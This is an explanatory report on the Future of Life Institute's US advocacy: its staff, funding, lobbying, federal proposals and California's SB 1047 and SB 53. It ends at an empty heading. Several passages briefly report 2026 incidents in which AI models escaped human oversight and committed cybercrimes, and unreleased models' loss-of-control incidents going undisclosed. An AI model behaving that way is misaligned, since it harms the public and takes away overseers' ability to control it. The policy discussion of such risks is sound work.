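# The Future of Life Institute's policy work and advocacy in the United States

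## Who runs FLI's policy work in the United States?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence. Five people started it in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. All five sat on the board in May 2026, according to FLI's *Our people*, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. FLI is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It wants American law to place binding duties, including safety checks before release and liability for harm, on companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It also wants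 states to stay free to pass such rules.

### Preemption and the limits on lobbying

Much of the American debate over AI is about whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law openly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that they leave no room for state law.

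How much power the states lose depends on how the federal law is drafted. They can pass stricter rules under a federal minimum standard but not under a federal maximum. A moratorium is harsher still, because it bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years and need not replace them with any federal rule. President Trump's allies in Congress tried to pass a ten-year moratorium in the summer of 2025 but failed because Senate Republicans objected, as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). A president cannot preempt state law just by signing an order, so the one Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge in court state AI laws that conflict with the administration's light-touch policy. A lasting federal standard would still require an act of Congress.

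FLI may lobby, within limits. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, according to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, an entry in InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's online guide to advocacy groups. Donors to such a charity can deduct their gifts. In return, the charity may never support or oppose a candidate, and lobbying may not make up a "substantial part" of its activities. Because the threshold for "substantial" is unclear, the law offers a fixed scale as an alternative. A charity that chooses it may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. At most a quarter of that allowance may go toward urging the public to press legislators about a bill. On the $16.1 million that FLI spent in 2021, the scale would have allowed roughly $950,000.

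The tax code defines lobbying narrowly, though, as attempts to influence legislation. Comments to a federal agency about its regulations don't count. Neither does a research report that presents the facts on a bill fully enough for readers to form their own opinions, nor most advertising about the dangers of AI that doesn't refer to particular bills. A charity can therefore spend far more on shaping policy than it reports as lobbying. The public learns about this work mainly through disclosures under a separate statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The act requires lobbying firms to report each quarter what they earned from each client, to the nearest $10,000, and which issues, agencies and houses of Congress the work concerned. Organizations that employ their own lobbyists report their lobbying expenses instead of income.

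### The staff

Michael Kleinman runs FLI's policy work in the United States as Head of US Policy. He came to FLI from Meta's AI policy team, and before that was Senior Director of Tech and Human Rights at Amnesty International USA. Before turning to technology, he did humanitarian work in war zones, including Iraq and Afghanistan, according to FLI's *Michael Kleinman*. He still held the post on 5 November 2026, when he responded to the Senate results of the midterm elections in his *Statement* (2026).

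Jason Van Beek, the Chief Government Affairs Officer, has the most direct connection to Republicans in Washington. He was general counsel to John Thune, the South Dakota senator who became Majority Leader in January 2025. FLI's *Jason Van Beek* also lists a master's degree in strategic studies from the Naval War College. His hiring suggests that FLI, best known for demanding a halt to AI training, wants influence with Republicans, who controlled what reached the Senate floor and whose senators sank the moratorium on state AI laws.

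Hamza Chaudhry is AI and National Security Lead. He works from Washington, where he handles FLI's dealings with the federal government on AI's links to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, AI in military systems (including nuclear command and control), and the security of computing hardware. He is also in charge of grantmaking in this area, according to his FLI biography, *Hamza Chaudhry*. In 2026 FLI advertised a job with the same title, *AI & National Security Lead*, paying $134,000 to $210,000 a year and reporting to Kleinman. FLI may be seeking a successor or adding a second post, though Chaudhry's biography was still on its site in August.

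Dalia Hashad, Chief State Affairs Officer, and Alexandra Tsalidis, State Engagement Specialist, cover the state legislatures, where AI regulation has moved faster than in Congress. Three other posts focus on work outside government. Wes McEnany is Labor Outreach and Coalition Builder, David Atkinson is Litigation Strategist, and Brian J. A. Boyd is US Faith Liaison, a job FLI places in its Futures program rather than under policy. A litigation post makes sense now that the Justice Department has orders to challenge state AI laws in court, though FLI could also use one to take legal action against companies.

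All of these posts appear in the May 2026 version of the staff page, which lists twenty people under policy. About a third of them work on American government or American constituencies, and roughly as many deal with Europe, Britain, Korea, the Middle East or the United Nations. In March 2026 the advertisement *US Policy Team Member* (2026) offered two jobs under Kleinman for people who would spend much of their time on Capitol Hill and build networks in both parties.

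Kleinman's predecessors had a different profile. Jared Brown led FLI's US policy until about 2022, and Landon Klein was Director of US Policy from roughly 2023 through 2024. Klein has a doctorate in neurosciences and entered politics through a science fellowship in the California legislature, then advised the State Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on bills about data, surveillance and AI, according to FLI's *Landon Klein*. That background suits someone who reads and drafts legislation. The later hires can do that work too (Van Beek and Kleinman both trained as lawyers), but FLI hired several of them because they can reach Republican senators, unions or churches.

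One reason for the shift is that most voters don't share FLI's founding worry about existential risk. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks this risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Someone who wants strict rules for frontier models to protect workers, children and family life has many more natural allies than someone who wants them because the models might kill everyone. A labor organizer and a faith liaison are well placed to find those allies.

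*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released that March, sets out priorities for AI policy. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America also signed. FLI did much of the work of bringing these groups together. In early January, it gathered about 90 political, church and union figures in a New Orleans hotel without telling them who else was coming, according to *Pro human ai declaration fli* (2026), a copy of a story from The Verge.

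### The money

FLI was a small organization until 2021. In 2020 it took in $482,479 and spent slightly less. The next year its revenue rose to $549.5 million, by InfluenceWatch's figures, because of a cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the Ethereum blockchain. FLI's assets that year were $537 million, enough to cover its 2021 spending for 33 years. Very few advocacy groups receive an endowment in a single gift. The gift lets FLI keep staff on three continents and run public campaigns such as Protect What's Human without an annual appeal to donors.

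Little of that money appears in federal lobbying records. A team around Tony Samp, a former adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich and the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, did FLI's earlier lobbying. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* traces that work through bills from 2021 to 2024. The bills were mostly about science funding: the annual appropriations for the National Science Foundation and the federal standards agency NIST, and the legislation that became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. By late 2025 Samp headed the AI policy practice at the law firm DLA Piper, whose clients include OpenAI.

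FLI then hired another law firm, Dentons, which registered to lobby for it on "artificial intelligence policy issues". Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying filings, puts the Dentons total at about $450,000 through March 2026. This is probably too low, because Dentons was already filing for FLI before June 2024, according to ProPublica's record of the engagement, while Congress.wiki lists only five quarterly reports, apparently those from January 2025 to March 2026. Those five would average $90,000 a quarter. The total also excludes any fees for a second firm, BG Advocacy of Los Angeles, which took FLI on as a client in February 2026.

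Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful comparison because it is also a newcomer to Washington. It spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and another $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The total of about $4.7 million is roughly ten times the $450,000 in FLI's Dentons filings for the same five quarters. The gap has probably grown since, as Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter lists seven lobbyists working on issues that include chip exports, defense procurement and children's online safety.

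Meta spends more on lobbying than Anthropic. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, about sixteen times what Dentons reported for FLI over five quarters. The Project On Government Oversight found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024.

These sums are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's lobbyists also work on its government contracts and energy supply, and the company favors some regulation of its own industry, so not all of its spending opposes FLI. The Dentons figure excludes FLI's grants, its advertising, and the salaries of Kleinman's team. The companies spend far more than FLI on lobbying in the strict sense, but lobbying filings don't show how much either side spends to shape opinion about AI risk.

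### Donors and independence

FLI's critics begin their case with that second kind of money. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's AI adviser, argued on X that public distrust of AI is manufactured. He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped the groups that warn of AI catastrophe for years. According to Fortune (2025), Weiss-Blatt counts hundreds of such groups and traces much of their funding to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where charitable money does the most good. She names Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX, and puts their combined giving at more than $1 billion.

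The part about concentrated money fits FLI well. One of the four people on Weiss-Blatt's list sits on its board, and another supplied nearly all of its money. FLI has also recruited from the movement, advertising for a new Director of US Policy on the Effective Altruism Forum and citing its "resourcing" as a reason the job would matter. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", a common complaint among FLI's allies. That is nearly true of lobbying and campaign spending, but it leaves out the billion dollars in philanthropy.

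FLI says its largest gift, from Buterin, came without conditions. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, has answered the charge that the movement is a front for a few rich men by pointing to its supporters. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026 that no other issue has Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side. This only partly answers Weiss-Blatt, because FLI's money helped bring that coalition together, and a long list of endorsers cannot prove that it would have formed without help.

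Sacks' larger claim, that a billion dollars of philanthropy manufactured the public's distrust, is weaker. If it were true, one would expect people to share the donors' fear of extinction, but they worry more about their jobs and relationships, and extinction comes last. It looks more as if FLI found an existing discontent and hired people who could speak to it.

Tallinn's investment in Anthropic also raises a question about FLI's independence that is unrelated to effective altruism. He is a founder and board member of FLI, and in 2021 he led the first large funding round for Anthropic, one of the companies that FLI wants Congress to regulate.

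## What has FLI asked Congress and federal agencies to do?

Since 2023 FLI has asked Congress for a law that would stop companies from releasing a powerful AI model until independent experts have checked it. It has also asked for a federal AI regulator, liability for harm and a ban on systems that nobody can control. FLI first put these ideas to a Democratic Senate majority and later reworded some of them for the Trump administration. On 4 December 2026 it published a draft law covering two of its proposals, the checks and the ban.

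### Tegmark at the Senate forum

In the autumn of 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums. Experts briefed senators on subjects such as the workforce, elections and privacy, so that they would understand the policy choices before anyone drafted major legislation. Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, attended the second forum, on innovation, on 24 October. Schumer had invited 23 experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, and Tegmark said that lawmakers were acting too slowly on existential risk.

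The forums had no audience, unlike a public hearing, where committee members question witnesses on the record and in front of the press. FLI nevertheless calls the paper that Tegmark submitted "written testimony". Participants sent in statements of up to five pages beforehand, as Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained when he published his own (Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Schumer's office put statements online, including Tegmark's, so outsiders can read what he asked for, but not how the senators responded or whether anyone in the room challenged him.

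In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, general-purpose systems that people can control, and "uncontrollable" superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability at virtually every cognitive task. He argued that the first two could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of, so nobody needed to build the third.

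His main recommendation was a licensing system. Developers of highly capable general-purpose models, and of narrow systems for risky settings such as critical infrastructure, would need an independent audit and a license before deployment. Auditors would review a developer's safety and security plans before training began, then weigh the finished model's risks against its benefits. They would also consider what could happen if the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which nobody can withdraw once public. Monitoring would continue after release, as it does for drugs. A developer that couldn't prove its model was fit for release would have to hold it back. Uncontrollable systems would get no license until adequate safeguards existed.

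Tegmark's other four recommendations would help such a system work. Congress would set binding cybersecurity standards and require companies to register large purchases of computing power and large training runs. One federal authority would oversee general-purpose AI, while existing agencies would mostly continue to oversee narrow systems in fields such as finance and health care. Developers would be liable for harm that their advanced models cause, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI output. The federal government would also spend more on safety research and on ways to measure risk.

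Because the forum was about innovation, Tegmark also argued that these rules wouldn't stifle it. He credited federal regulators with making air travel and medicines safe enough for both industries to thrive. He also cited the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had known about the design flaw but had not warned customers, and the United States authorized no new nuclear plants for over 30 years afterward. He argued that an AI disaster could set AI back in the same way.

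The nuclear example only partly supports Tegmark's argument. Reactors already needed a federal license in 1979, so licensing did not prevent the accident, and he says the rules that followed helped make new plants too expensive to build. The example does show that one accident can turn the public against a technology for a generation.

Other participants were less worried about superintelligence. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under President Biden, spoke at the same forum about AI's effect on the economy. Her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023) cited a study that found AI could replace 300 million full-time jobs but could also create jobs and raise global GDP by 7%. At the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", Bourgon argued that humanity should expect to lose control of very capable AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng disagreed in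 his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which compared AI to electricity and called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". If Ng is right, Tegmark's licenses would delay useful products to prevent an unlikely disaster.

FLI made the same request elsewhere. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode, backed tiered federal licensing along the lines proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. FLI also gave a presentation to the House task force on AI, whose chairman, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, later co-wrote a major bill on frontier models. A month after Schumer's group published its policy roadmap in May 2024, FLI responded with *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), which asked again for a central federal authority and for independent auditors, this time with the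 power to block a release.

### From voluntary to mandatory rules

Presidents can act faster than Congress, but they have mostly offered AI companies guidance and voluntary agreements. FLI has welcomed several of these steps, each time asking for binding requirements as well.

In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, with instructions for national security agencies on how to buy and use the technology. The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, the government's main point of contact for evaluating models. In the *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry, who now leads FLI's national security work, called the memorandum a critical step but warned against treating AI purely as a competition, because a stable system of international rules would need the cooperation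 of US rivals. He also wanted the government to replace voluntary commitments with "compulsory requirements for safe AI".

FLI's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (March 2025), written for a new administration, opens with a chapter on how to "protect the presidency" from losing power to an out-of-control AI or a rival authority. FLI asked the administration to require an off-switch in all advanced AI and to halt the development of systems that might escape human control, including any that can improve or copy themselves. In 2023 Tegmark had wanted Congress to refuse these systems a license, but FLI's argument for stopping them now appealed to the president's interest in keeping his own power.

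In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models. In a 3 June statement, FLI's president called the order "an important step in the right direction" but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". Companies can skip a voluntary review, and those under the most pressure to release quickly have the most reason to. Trump later announced a "morally binding" pact with AI companies, which also relies largely on the companies to police themselves, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

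FLI gave a fuller version of its case on 16 September 2026, when it joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups in a letter to Schumer and to Van Beek's former boss, John Thune. The letter, which ARI (2026) published (the initials stand for Americans for Responsible Innovation), makes three main requests:

- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
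- Audits of AI models should be mandatory and independent.
- Federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed.

The signatories pointed to that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They acknowledged that companies had become more open, but said the companies had not fully disclosed loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. That is a good argument for mandatory audits in particular, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping its promises if the company decides what to disclose.

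### AI and national security

Chaudhry's work also reaches people who would not sign a letter about superintelligence. FLI and the Federation of American Scientists held workshops on how AI affects biological threats, cyberattacks, nuclear risk and the military. The Federation, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, published the resulting report, *Converging Risks*, in May 2026.

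The report describes three views of AI: that it is overhyped, that it is powerful but manageable, and that it may become autonomous and escape control. It focuses on the last two, without assuming that AI will become superhuman, and analyzes them using a formula from security planning in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers who might do harm and their capabilities, vulnerability covers weaknesses in systems and institutions, and consequence covers the resulting damage.

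AI can raise all three factors at once. It might help an amateur with dangerous biology, add opaque software to the systems that should detect the attempt, and leave officials less time to respond. Because the factors multiply, the overall risk would more than triple if each rose by half. The formula works less well for an AI that escapes control, because the weakness in oversight then becomes the source of the threat.

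The report's first recommendation is that government agencies hire enough technical experts to judge claims about AI without relying on the companies. It also calls for better tests, stronger security for models, incident reports, and plans for coping with cyberattacks and disease outbreaks. It would require approval and independent review for risky uses, such as military decision support and systems close to nuclear weapons, with more scrutiny for greater risks. It also suggests delaying or restricting broad access to capabilities that help attackers more than defenders.

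These proposals are milder than FLI's own. The approvals apply to dangerous uses rather than to every powerful model, and the main recommendations would not ban any type of system. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could support nearly all of them. This makes the report useful to FLI in security circles, but a weak endorsement of FLI's more drastic demands.

### The AI Threat Prevention Act

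Chaudhry also wrote the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which FLI published on 4 December 2026. It is a model bill, a draft law that an outside group writes in the hope that a legislator will take it up. The text names no sponsor in Congress and has no legal standing until a member introduces it.

The bill covers AI systems that can enable cyberattacks, could help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys them, and it would ban the most dangerous ones. FLI justifies this partly by saying that AI "consistently" evades human controls, which is too strong. The summer's incidents show that models sometimes do, which is reason enough to test them.

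The requirement to test models before use, and not just before deployment, could matter a great deal because a company can use a model for its own research long before it sells access to customers, and the model could escape control during that time. The September letter also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally.

If a company trained a model that was good at designing pathogens, FLI's bill would have independent testers examine it before the company put it to use, even if no one suspected a problem. If they found that it was one of the most dangerous systems, the ban would keep it from ever reaching customers. If it passed, the company could presumably go ahead, delayed only by the tests.

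Anthropic's draft bill would treat the same model differently. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the company and its models. The company could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who discovered the pathogen risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. The department would then have to make its own case to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

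The judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or include death or serious injury for more than 50 people, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). If the evidence suggested that a pathogen would kill 40 people and cause $600 million in damage, the bill would not let the government block the model. The requirement that the risk be "imminent" may be an even bigger obstacle than these thresholds, because a new model can be dangerous long before anyone can identify a particular attack.

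Anthropic's reasons for these limits are that the thresholds mirror California's AI laws and that a judge would stop an administration from shutting down a model to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), accepted that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic, but still thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill that Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, so companies could choose the most lenient one. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of allowing it. However, Hashim thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

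The draft also falls short of what FLI and its allies had asked for in September. It would not let Commerce set standards for safe models or for evaluators, and it would preempt state laws on frontier models. After the backlash, Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption language, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to intervene much earlier than either FLI or Anthropic. Under their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September 2026, the company in the example might not have been able to train its model. The act would halt development of the most advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and superintelligence would remain illegal. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years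 in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence very broadly, to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would ban many general-purpose systems about as capable as the brightest human minds, a category Tegmark classed as controllable in 2023 and thought society could safely use under license.

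Sanders does have ties to FLI's campaign. Eight days before he unveiled the bill, he spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, an FLI project, as a photograph in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed his bill. The bill is unlikely to pass because Republicans control Congress and have struggled to agree even on milder rules, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Republicans may find FLI's model bill easier to accept, since it would ban only the most dangerous systems and let companies release the rest after testing.

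### Can anyone test for these dangers?

Opponents of strict rules usually start with the benefits the public would lose. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded to the Sanders bill by arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Tegmark had answered this objection in 2023 by saying that existing systems could already deliver nearly all of these benefits. That was a guess about the future, and it gets harder to defend whenever a stronger model does something useful that its predecessors couldn't. The objection has less force against FLI's bill, because a test only delays a safe model.

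Measurement is a more serious problem for FLI. In a critique of a different federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that experts have not agreed on how to evaluate loss of control, or even a model's ability to assist with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. That framework would leave the government to develop the methods later with the companies it was supposed to measure. FLI's bill relies on tests for many of the same dangers. If the tests are poor, a dangerous model could pass and be sold with apparent official approval, and a harmless one could fail.

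Since Tegmark's statement, FLI's answer has been to put the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody can show that a model is safe, the company should not release it, just as a drug company may not sell a medicine it has not shown to be safe. Tegmark also asked Congress to fund research into better tests. The position is consistent, but it makes the rule much stricter than it sounds. Drug trials work because researchers know which disease they are treating and what dose they are giving. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and users keep finding new uses for it after release. If regulators demanded real proof of safety, they might have to reject every frontier model, including those that would have done no harm.

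Congress could instead fund better tests first and make them mandatory once they work. The Federation of American Scientists' report, which came out of FLI's workshops, supports the first step by calling for better evaluations and for benchmarks that measure what they claim to. But companies would keep releasing stronger models while researchers developed the tests, and FLI wants to stop those releases.

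## Which state AI laws has FLI campaigned for?

In 2024 FLI campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later FLI welcomed SB 53, the weaker law that California adopted instead. In 2026 FLI turned its state work to jobs and children, with advertisements in five states, a partnership with Florida and a model bill on chatbots.

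### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

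The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency could revise the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

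The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test for critical harm. They would then have had to assess the model and add safeguards before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, and they could not have released it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general. Like FLI's later AI Threat Prevention Act, the bill would have covered models that a company used only internally, but it would have left the testing to the company.

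The bill also protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. They could tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a violation or about any dangerous model, even one too small to fall under the bill's other rules.

Apart from penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers, a developer could be fined only if its violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could probably have asked a judge to stop a reckless release before anyone was hurt, because the final text applied the condition of harm or imminent threat only to fines and listed court orders separately. FLI also read the bill this way. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's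 AI safety bill* (2024), however, said that an amendment requested by Anthropic had weakened the bill by stopping the attorney general from suing until harm was imminent.

Suppose one company spent $150 million on computing power to train a model above the threshold, and another spent $40 million. The first would have all of these duties. If it skipped its tests and criminals then used the model in a cyberattack that the tests would have shown to be a risk, it could face a fine of up to $15 million, plus damages. The second company would have no duties, even if its model was better at designing pathogens. It could also fine-tune the first company's model for $5 million without becoming a developer under the bill.

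### FLI's campaign and the opposition

California bills often have sponsors, outside groups that help a legislator write and promote them. FLI did not sponsor SB 1047. The sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, FLI's partner on the federal licensing proposal.

FLI concentrated on persuading the public and Governor Newsom. Its outreach team published an explainer, *SB 1047* (2024), on 20 August 2024. FLI also paid for a newspaper advertisement addressed to Newsom that read, "Protect the public. Protect innovation. Sign SB1047 today." Tegmark discussed the bill on the program Rich on Tech, and Aguirre spoke to the news site Semafor. FLI's newsletter, *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk*, went to more than 43,000 subscribers. It listed supporters such as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and cited a poll in which 77% of Californians backed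 the bill's rules.

Many opponents feared the bill would harm open-source AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. Developers of open models publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify a copy. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would make this impossible, since a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. FLI replied in its explainer that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control, which exempted most open-source ones. This was true of the final text, although Brookings found the earlier wording ambiguous.

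FLI's reply did not address the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which still applied to open models. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that knew this and still published a dangerous model might struggle to convince a jury that it had taken reasonable care. A model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon is a good reason not to publish it, but the bill would have made open release legally riskier for the largest developers.

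The objection about startups was weaker, because very few startups spend $100 million training a model. FLI also pointed out that no model then available met the threshold. Startups could still have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped publishing models for them to build on. Ghaffary (2024) reports in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator both had lobbyists working on the bill.

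OpenAI argued that Congress should write the rules, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Eight members of Congress also urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024). Wiener said he would support a federal law but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology. FLI also wants a federal law, but Congress has not passed one in the two years since, which weakens the patchwork argument.

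In a letter, NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, and seven other organizations made a more basic objection. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating how companies develop it. The cybercrimes that AI models committed in the summer of 2026 weaken both points, though they fell far short of mass casualties. Punishing human misuse does little about a model that acts on its own.

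### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress.

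Newsom was right that training cost is a poor measure of danger. As training gets cheaper, a model as capable as one that once cost $100 million can fall below the threshold. But that is a reason for a broader bill, which startups would have liked even less. His complaint about basic functions is less convincing, because a developer can't know in advance whether a customer will use a general-purpose model to write emails or to attack a water system.

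Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, called the decision "incredibly disappointing". He said the bill would only have held the largest companies to safety promises they had already made, and that their "furious lobbying" showed they wanted to "be accountable to no one". Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that, with a bill like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was", which lends some support to the idea that lobbying mattered. But Aguirre's explanation doesn't fit every opponent. Li's worry about open models, for example, had nothing to do with escaping accountability.

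### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put those ideas into law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, whose sponsors had included the center's lobbying arm.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
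|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Illegal | Not prohibited, but the company must publish a risk assessment |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life |
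| Maximum fine | 10% of computing costs, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, even without harm |

Under SB 53, the company with the $150 million model could release it despite a serious risk of a cyberattack, as long as it described that risk honestly. The maximum fine of $1 million would be small for a company of that size. It was originally $10 million, but late amendments reduced it and gave lighter duties to developers that make less than $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The new whistleblower protections also cover fewer people, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks.

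SB 53 does improve on the earlier bill in some ways. The attorney general can fine a company for breaking the reporting rules without waiting for an accident. Every three months, developers must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the public would otherwise know little about.

FLI's head of US policy still called the law "a landmark moment", though he added that more work remained (Kleinman, 2025, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*). He presented it as proof that states could act after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against stopping them, and said red and blue states would have to keep "filling the void" until strong federal standards existed. A modest law signed by a cautious governor was useful evidence for that argument.

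However, Kleinman went too far in comparing SB 53 to the safeguards for medicines and aircraft, because SB 53 lets a developer release a model without anyone's approval. Aguirre later called outside testing before release the "bare minimum".

### Protect What's Human

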